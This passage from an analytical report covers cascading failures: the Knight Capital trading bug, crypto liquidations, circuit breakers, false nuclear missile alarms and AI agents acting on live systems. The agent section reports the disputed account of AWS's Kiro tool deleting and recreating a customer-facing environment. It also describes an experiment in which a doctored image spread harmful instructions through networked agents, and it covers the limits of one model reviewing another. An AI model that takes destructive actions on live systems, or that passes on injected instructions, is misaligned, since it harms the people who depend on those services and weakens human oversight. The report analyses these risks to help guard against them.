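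Knight was preparing its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Starting on 27 July, staff installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, it moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped Power Peg, and did not retest the function.

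The setting started the new service on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then ran Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error, but the SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed them as alerts. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

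The fault at Knight was in a router that the firm controlled and could have disconnected. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the problem early. The same check would have found nothing wrong in May 2010, because the senders intended every order they placed.

### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025

Many cryptocurrency traders borrow to increase their bets. Someone with $10 can hold a $100 position, but a 10 per cent fall wipes out the $10. Before that happens, the exchange protects itself by automatically selling the position into the falling market, which is called a *liquidation*.

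Suppose a coin falls from $100 to $95 on bad news, and each round of forced sales lowers the price by another $3. If one group of traders has borrowed so much that it must sell when the price reaches $95, a second group at $92 and a third at $89, the price ends at $86. Without borrowing, it might have stayed at $95.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, and many smaller coins fell much further within minutes. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded, affecting over 1.6 million traders. It thought the true figure was higher because some exchanges report only part of their liquidations. The $19 billion is the size of the positions closed, and the traders' own losses were smaller.

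Some exchanges also closed profitable positions because the losing side could no longer pay. This keeps an exchange solvent, but it can remove half of a trader's hedge and leave the other half exposed. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had pledged USDe as security for loans, so the low price on Binance triggered further liquidations. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation, but said the token's steepest fall had come after the wider market's low point.

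No authority could pause the whole cryptocurrency market, which runs day and night on exchanges in many countries. If one exchange paused trading, its customers would be unable to sell while prices kept moving on the others, and they could face liquidation as soon as it reopened.

### When a pause helps

The exchange's safeguard in May 2010 was a form of *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops or limits trading after a large price move. It paused trading for five seconds when the next trades would have moved the E-mini's price too far at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

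The timing suggests that the pause worked, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. The selling program sold faster after the pause than before, yet the price rose, so buyers must have returned. CME Group, which had an obvious interest in showing that its own safeguard had worked, used the episode to argue for similar pauses in all markets.

The pause did not protect the stock market, where many of the absurd trades happened after it. The stock market had rules for halting all trading, but the fall was too small to trigger them. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10 per cent in five minutes, and in September it extended the rule to more shares and some funds. Regulators later replaced this rule with limits that block trades outside a moving price band, which would have prevented trades at a penny.

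Prices can keep falling after a circuit breaker halts trading if investors still have a good reason to sell. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US markets halted for 15 minutes on each of four days after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on three of the four days the index closed below its level at the halt.

A pause can also speed up selling if traders see it coming. Investors who expect the market to close at a certain price have a reason to sell before it gets there. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. On 4 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of the first halt ending. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began, and the authorities suspended the scheme.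 Fears about the currency had already been driving prices down, so the magnet effect was probably only part of the cause, but the two limits were so close together that investors had little reason to wait before selling.

Pausing shares one at a time can also disrupt the pricing of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges made nearly 1,300 separate pauses. Market makers struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The private pauses of May 2010 had a similar drawback, because they removed buyers while sell orders kept coming. A market-wide pause stops both buying and selling and gives buyers time to return.

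## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In 1979 and 1980, computers at the US missile warning centre falsely reported Soviet attacks, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American ones. The alarms harmed nobody, but a wrong response could have led to nuclear war, the gravest harm of any case in this report. Real missiles would have arrived within about half an hour, and officers could not pause them as the futures market was paused for five seconds in May 2010 to give traders time to reconsider.

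### From sensors to command posts

The United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and with ground radars, which then tracked the missile itself. Something that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor will rarely cause one in a radar, so each system was a check on the other.

Warnings went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, was in Nebraska. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts, while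 other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD. NORAD analysed all the data and passed on the results. For submarine-launched missiles, officers at the other three posts could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensors' own data.

All of this depended on NORAD's computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. It called the communications segment the most critical part because it controlled all incoming and outgoing messages.

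When the data looked suspicious, the posts held a telephone conference at one of three levels. Duty officers handled the lowest, a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Missile display conferences were routine, with 1,544 held in 1979 about harmless events and 78 about possible threats to North America. As of October 1980, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

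### A simulated attack on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as having the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. It was convincing because the data came from a simulated attack designed to look real. NORAD was testing software on the computers that handled real warnings, and the simulation data reached the live system.

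Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) called this a distortion, because the simulation had moved to the live display for unexplained reasons. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

The false attack also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the alarm ended after six minutes because satellite data did not confirm any missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but the fighters and the command post had taken off anyway.

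NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, but his figure of 2,200 is closer to the numbers on the screens in June.

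### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Using this format tested the same circuits and displays as a real warning, but it also meant that one wrong digit could turn a line check into a false attack warning. If the line check had used a different format, the same error would probably have produced only a garbled status report.

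In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled these messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. The device handled data that NORAD's computers had already analysed, so NORAD's own screens stayed clear. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the others. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on nuclear forces, compared the declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). They give these missile counts:

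| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none recorded | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, later probably 220 | none recorded |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

The numbers differed because the chip randomly altered different digits in the messages to different posts. If a count has four digits and each zero has an even chance of becoming a 2, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible counts, so two posts would show the same count only one time in 16.

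Podvig noted that the chip's reported behaviour does not explain the 6 or the 9,000. In the usual binary code for digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2, but it would take two wrong bits to turn a 0 into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001). The chip may have failed in more than one way, or the records may be wrong. In July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, although engineers still concluded that it was the cause.

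The false counts on 28 May lasted only seconds, and nobody called a conference. On 3 June, the false counts began at about 2.25 a.m. Eastern time. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but two minutes after the first display SAC's duty controller ordered crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and six minutes later the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

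The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference at 2.39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later, when every post already believed the data was false. Hart and Goldwater explained the second conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig reasonably called this "way too generous", because the second conference set off further preparations for war. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, by the senators' account after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's aircraft taxied into position but did not take off. SAC ended its alert at 2.58.

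According to the senators, three signs revealed the error: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The direct line from the sensors was a planned safeguard, but the disagreement between posts was luck, since a faulty chip could have sent them all the same false count.

NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration, still on the live system, to reproduce the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes, although NORAD had ruled out an attack within about four. GAO listed a threat assessment conference that day, but this was probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, said that the incident had stayed below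 that level.

NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, a kind of backup that Britain's flight-plan service lacked in 2023. It also used a separate format for messages that tested the communication lines, added error checks and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The changes were sensible, but GAO later told Congress that false events had not stopped.

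After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own, which the Americans would then see. A US official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Such an exchange would be a cascade between two warning systems. Neither side could end it just by finding its own faulty chip, because each would be reacting to real preparations by the other.

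### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the system's warning centre south of Moscow, decided that the alarm was false.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the usual explanation. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of a long, narrow orbit. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, through a thick layer of air that normally absorbed stray sunlight. That night, near the autumn equinox, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to weaken it. As the light caught different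 clouds, the system would have counted several launches.

The alignment follows from geometry, but the clouds are inferred, and the article itself called the explanation a guess. It fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle, since the two satellites could not both face a reflection at the same moment.

Petrov often explained his reasons. He thought the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today. His main job was improving the system's software, so he was well placed to doubt it, and the military had put it into service before it was fully ready (Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018)).

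It is much less clear what would have happened if Petrov had judged differently. Forden and colleagues thought that the warnings might have gone automatically to the General Staff, and could not establish who had authority to launch. Available evidence on Soviet planning suggests that several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and that leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

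His reasoning also would not have worked in Colorado in 1979. He doubted the warning because five missiles seemed too few for an attack, but the 1979 warning showed 1,400 in a plausible pattern, which is what an officer would expect to see in a real attack. Only an independent sensor could show that those missiles were false.

### Can careful organisations prevent such accidents?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little chance to stop or improvise.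 A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to correct most mistakes. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

He thought staff running such systems face conflicting demands. They need freedom to work out what a strange combination of events means, but they also need to follow fixed procedures at once because there is so little time. Extra safety devices may not help, since each can interact with the rest of the system in new ways. For example, NORAD's line check, meant to confirm that the lines worked, became the source of the false attack warnings.

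Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. They studied naval aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, and their approach became known as *high-reliability theory*. Leaders in these organisations put safety first, people and equipment had backups, and staff trained constantly. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but the people closest to a problem could act on it when work became intense. If this is right, an organisation can meet both of Perrow's demands by switching between them.

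The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high reliability. But the theories also predict different things about near misses, such as whether backups work independently and whether organisations learn from their mistakes, so Sagan looked for incidents that had come close to disaster.

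During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because a test tape was running when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In January 1968, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a bomber there to check, if it lost contact with the radar, whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in an attack.

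Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also argued that organisations learn badly because they have reputations to protect. In 1979 and 1980, officials blamed a chip or an individual's mistake rather than their design of the command system. The repeated testing on the live system in June 1980, seven months after a test had caused the November 1979 alarm, supports his argument. But work on the separate test site was under way by then and the site opened that September, so NORAD did learn, though slowly.

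La Porte objected that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley work. The researchers had described how certain organisations managed to be so reliable, and had never claimed that good management guarantees safety. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because Perrow did not claim that care is useless.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow acknowledged that he had placed industries on his chart by his own judgement. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 1999 that the terms were too vague to test and that the theory explained only a small class of accidents. If people decide how complex a system was after it has failed, the theory can't be proved wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues made a related objection to the Berkeley group's use of air traffic control as a main example. Controllers keep aircraft far enough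 apart to leave time for correcting mistakes, so their good record is weak evidence about tightly coupled systems. The terms may still be measurable within one industry. In a 2001 study, Frederick Wolf scored American oil refineries for complexity and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances.

Coupling is also partly a choice. The United States kept the option of launching its missiles before the attacking ones landed, and National Security Archive (2019) noted that successive presidents had continued to support prompt launch despite critics inside the government. Waiting for confirmed explosions would give officers more time to find a faulty chip, but it would risk losing missiles on the ground. Perrow's argument is strongest where owners cannot or will not accept the delay.

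### What a near miss can prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had recognised the false data and taken no irreversible step. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both were describing the same record, and the fact that no war followed does little to show which was right.

Suppose that strong safeguards would make the chance of war from a serious false alarm negligible, while weak ones would make it 1 in 50. Even with weak safeguards, the chance of getting through the four alarms of 9 November, 3 June, 6 June and 26 September is

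0.98⁴ = 0.92, or 92 per cent.

Someone who initially thought strong and weak safeguards equally likely should therefore become only 52 per cent confident that they were strong. Four escapes are almost no evidence of strong safeguards, although a risk of 1 in 50 for each alarm would be terrible. The record is also biased, because if one of the alarms had led to nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it.

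A false alarm is better evidence for the safeguards if a planned check stopped it, other checks remained in reserve, and the same thing would have happened in less favourable circumstances. The June 1980 alarm meets this standard fairly well. The planned check against direct sensor data worked within minutes, and several more decisions stood between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. In November 1979 the independent sensors also worked, but the warning had been more convincing and the response stronger. The 1983 alarm gives the safeguards the least support, because it came from a single kind of sensor and much seems to have depended on one sceptical officer.

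Sagan's argument about worse days is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that a false alarm could have coincided with real Soviet missile tests. In March 1980, for example, a Soviet training launch of four missiles led to a threat assessment conference of its own. If each of the 78 possible threats in 1979 took ten minutes to resolve, they occupied

78 × 10 ÷ 525,600 = 0.0015 of the year,

so a false alarm at a random moment had about a 1 in 670 chance of coinciding with one. That is reassuring, but a political crisis can last for weeks, and both sides are then likely to hold more exercises, put more forces on alert and expect the worst. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in tense times but not during a direct confrontation, and nobody had arranged that.

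Records of every false message, including those that officers dismissed in seconds, would provide better evidence. NORAD kept no such records before June 1980 and could only estimate that there were two or three false messages a year. Unannounced drills on a separate system would also help, particularly if they simulated a plausible attack while one of the usual checks was out of service. Soviet records from 1983 could show how far the alarm travelled and who else doubted it.

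## AI agents that change live systems

In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers could falsely report an attack, but people still decided how to respond. Some companies now let software decide how to respond to problems in their own systems. A *language model* is a program trained on huge amounts of writing to produce text, including computer code. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit settings or instruct other agents.

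An ordinary maintenance program follows written steps that engineers can read in advance, whereas an AI agent works out its steps as it goes. The agent can therefore deal with problems nobody planned for, but nobody reviews its next action beforehand unless a person has to approve it.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages at AWS, its cloud business. The Decoder summarised the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter said a customer-facing system had failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let a tool called Kiro make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an outage involving a second tool, Amazon Q Developer.

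Amazon replied on 20 February that the December interruption came from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

The two sides agree that AI tools were involved, though Amazon called this a coincidence. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that AWS had since begun requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. The 13-hour figure and the account of the deletion come from unnamed employees. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

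Both explanations of the December incident could be right. The excessive permissions were a latent defect, and if the employees' account is accurate, Kiro triggered the incident by deleting a live system. Amazon is right that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In February 2026, for example, an ordinary automated task at Cloudflare began deleting customers' address blocks by mistake. But an experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live system to repair it, so the same permissions may be more dangerous when an agent has them.

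Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this requires knowing what share of changes AI tools make and what share of outages they contribute to. If they make 5 per cent of changes, contributing to 5 per cent of outages would make them no riskier than average, while contributing to 25 per cent would make them five times as risky.

A second dispute followed in March, after disruptions to Amazon's shopping site. One lasted about six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reported that Amazon blamed a faulty code deployment. The Financial Times had obtained a briefing note that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning damage that spreads far beyond the original fault. The Indian Express's *Amazon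 looks to add stricter checks after outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, told staff Amazon would add "controlled friction" to important changes. Engineers would have to document changes more fully and get more approvals.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dated this reply to 11 March. The briefing note deserves some weight because Amazon wrote it for its own engineers, but listing a contributing factor there does not establish that it contributed to a particular outage. Amazon conceded that its systems had let a user's error affect more than it should have. Better partitions would have limited that damage whether or not AI played a part.

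Weak review also occurs outside Amazon. TechTarget cited a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48 per cent distrusted such code but did not always check it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool and so has an interest in the result.

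These outages were accidents, unlike cases in which agents pursued a goal against their instructions, which need different safeguards.

### Did hurried patching cause the outages of November 2026?

AI tools might also cause accidents without touching the system that fails. During the outages of November 2026, officials and security specialists argued that AI tools were finding flaws so quickly that companies were breaking things by rushing out *patches*, which are updates that repair flaws, often ones that attackers could exploit.

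Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was creating "enormous pressure" to patch systems at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said emergency patches often reached core infrastructure within hours, without full testing.

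Their main evidence was the number of patches. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who now works for an investment firm, said AI was helping companies find ten times as many flaws. A source at one large bank described a rush to deal with recent patches.

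These figures make the claim plausible. Suppose that each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. A year earlier, with about 60 fixes a month, Microsoft would have expected

60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.006 outages a month,

or one every 14 years. With 1,200 fixes it would expect 0.12 a month, or one every eight months. If hurried testing tripled the risk, the interval would fall to less than three months. But the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and none of the people quoted gave a real figure. Companies also bundle many fixes into one update, so the number of risky installations may have grown much less than the number of fixes.

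The explanations that organisations gave for their own outages lend the claim little support:

| Organisation | Stated cause | Fit with hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A defect in a fix that it began rolling out in July | Poor |
| FAA | A newly installed router | Poor, because it was part of a planned replacement |
| National Security Agency | Scheduled routine maintenance | Poor, unless the work included urgent patches |
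| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Unclear |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update | Possible |

Microsoft's outage is the best-documented case. iTnews reported that the faulty fix was already more than three months old, so the company had not rushed it out days before the outage. Microsoft also ruled out AI on 13 November, calling the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement reprinted in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). It had not yet settled on the cause, but its fuller account later gave no reason to suspect AI tools either. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy likewise said that the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no role in the ground stop.

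The worry predates the November outages. Earlier in 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge in updates, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. In the same article, Daniel Bechenea of the company Pentest-Tools pointed out that software makers could produce patches faster without their customers installing them any faster. The surge has arrived, but showing that it causes outages would require tracing an outage to a particular patch and to a test that the company skipped.

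Delaying patches to test them properly has its own risk, because a flaw that nobody is exploiting can become urgent once its patch is public. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. That suggests most patches could wait, but Google warned in November that attackers were using language models to study new updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it.

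### How an error passes from one agent to another

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the latest version and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

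Each step did little damage. If every rewrite preserved the same proportion of the correct answers, eight of them left

0.60 ÷ 0.96 = 0.625

of the original number, and the eighth root of 0.625 is 0.94. One rewrite therefore lost about 6 per cent, which somebody checking a single step might accept. The arrangement matters too. Had eight agents each worked from the original article, every version would have kept about 0.96 × 0.94 = 90 per cent. (The researchers tested only the chain, so this second figure is a calculation.) Going back to the source is thus a cheap way to stop errors from building up.

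A humorous rewrite is likely to drop some facts, and a missing fact is less harmful than a false one. Agents that copy exact settings would probably lose much less than these agents did. Even so, a fault summary passed through several agents could lose the one detail an engineer needs.

In a second experiment, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to agree on how to make way for an emergency vehicle. GPT-4 Vision, which can interpret images, described the road scenes to them. The researchers had trained one copy to pull over to the right, following American practice, and the other to the left, following Indian practice. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 for copies without the special training.

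Each trained copy followed its own rule correctly, so testing it alone would have revealed no fault. The researchers had designed the rules to clash, so the 77.5 per cent figure shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is. Hammond and colleagues expected better communication between agents to solve many such problems, but thought the danger would remain where agents have only a split second to act or where communicating takes too many resources.

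In a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues, one deliberately doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, one affected agent becomes more than a million after 20 steps. An accidental error could spread through the same connections, but usually less well, because nobody has designed it to make agents pass it on.

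### Whether one model can check another

Having a second model review an agent's changes is a good safeguard only if the two models make different mistakes. Britain's backup flight-plan processor didn't help in August 2023 because it made the same mistake as the primary.

Suppose agents propose 100 harmful changes in a year, and the model that reviews them shares a blind spot with the agents. It approves every harmful change within that blind spot and a small percentage of the others.

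| Harmful changes in the shared blind spot | Approved if the reviewer misses 5% of the others | Approved if it misses 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 43 | 40.6 |

The better reviewer cuts the harmful approvals by four-fifths when there is no shared blind spot, but hardly helps when 40 changes fall in one. In that case, the company would do better to find a reviewer with different weaknesses.

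Hammond and colleagues gave reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Few companies can afford to build the largest models, so many agents run on the same few. Those models learn from much of the same data, and some now learn from text that other models wrote. These reasons are based on how companies build the models and do not provide the number needed for the table's first column. The news-article experiment also had the weakness of relying on similar models. GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles and answered the questions, while GPT-4 wrote the questions and marked the answers, so a misunderstanding both models shared could have gone unnoticed.

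Models from different companies sometimes behave differently. Hammond and colleagues described a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Agents running on Claude, Anthropic's model, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4's rate started around 70 per cent and fell, and Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time. This is only indirect evidence about reviewing commands, because two models can cooperate at different rates and still approve the same bad command.

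The driving experiment shows a drawback of using different models. A different model may be a better reviewer but a worse partner if the two models follow incompatible conventions. A fixed rule can sometimes avoid both problems. For example, a rule that blocks any deletion of a live database without a person's approval does not depend on a model's judgement. Treadwell told Amazon's staff that the company would invest in both "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules like this one and safeguards that use agents.

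### Mechanisms observed and predicted

Hammond and colleagues expected networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, because companies can copy software cheaply and connect it to almost anything. Most of the mechanisms they described already exist in simpler systems. The evidence for language-model agents was much thinner when they published in February 2025:

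| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | Information gets worse as agents pass it on | Observed in the news-article experiment |
| Incompatible strategies | Agents that work well alone clash when they meet | Observed in the driving experiment |
| Correlated failure | Agents built on one model fail together | Predicted |
| Network rewiring | Agents change whom they deal with, or an update connects or cuts off many at once | Mostly predicted, with one harmless case on an online forum |
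| Feedback loops | Agents keep reacting to each other's actions | Observed in trading and pricing programs, predicted for newer agents |
| Sudden shifts | A small change abruptly alters how the whole group behaves | Demonstrated with simple learning programs |
| Chaos | Tiny initial differences make the outcome unpredictable | Demonstrated in simple settings, not seen in leading AI systems |

In the forum case, bots meant to enrich the discussion ended up replying to each other and sidelining the human members. Besides the Flash Crash, the best-known earlier feedback loop is from 2011, when two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Nobody had to pay that price, and a price cap would have stopped the increases.

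Correlated failure is the prediction that matters most for a large accident. It has already happened with ordinary software, when a CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers. A faulty update to a popular model could in principle affect the agents of thousands of companies at once. The faults would also be harder to recognise than a crash, because an agent may keep running normally while making poor decisions.

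Diagnosis would be difficult even without a common fault. When several agents are learning and acting at once, it can be unclear whose action produced a result. Hammond and colleagues raised this as an obstacle to training, but an engineer trying to end an outage would face the same problem.

### Do agents repair more than they break?

The strongest argument for giving agents access to live systems is that people respond to faults slowly. In November 2026, Microsoft's engineers took three hours to establish that they had too few working servers, and in 2023 NATS took more than four hours to find a way to isolate one flight plan. An agent that can read thousands of log entries in minutes might have shortened both outages.

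AI tools have already helped find flaws in code, as the surge in patches shows, and Neuberger thought that AI helped defenders of computer networks more than attackers. But ending an outage is a different task, because the evidence is incomplete and a wrong action can make matters worse. According to one of the AWS employees quoted by The Decoder, engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", and outages followed. If that is right, the attempted repair caused the outages.

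Agents could still come out ahead on average. Suppose that people take 60 minutes to repair a typical fault and an agent takes 5, but that one agent repair in 100 goes wrong and causes a 13-hour outage like the one alleged at AWS. The average outage with the agent is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 780 = 12.8 minutes.

The agent would remain better on average until about 7 per cent of its repairs went wrong. But the average doesn't show the rare long outages, which do the most harm when a hospital or a payment system depends on the service. If many companies used the same agent, it might also make the same mistaken repair at all of them at once.

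Operators may be able to get much of the benefit of these agents without letting them change live systems. In several of the outages described earlier, engineers spent hours finding the cause, and an agent needs only permission to read the logs to help with that. A person could then decide whether to carry out the repair it proposes. This would be slower than letting the agent act alone, but it would prevent a mistaken diagnosis from immediately leading to a deletion.

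The agent must also keep working during the outage. NDTV Profit reported that the Microsoft outage affected the connectors that link AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to Microsoft's systems. If a company relied on an agent that used one of these connectors to investigate its email failure, the agent could have lost access to those systems in the same outage.

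## What the cases share, and what stops a fault from spreading

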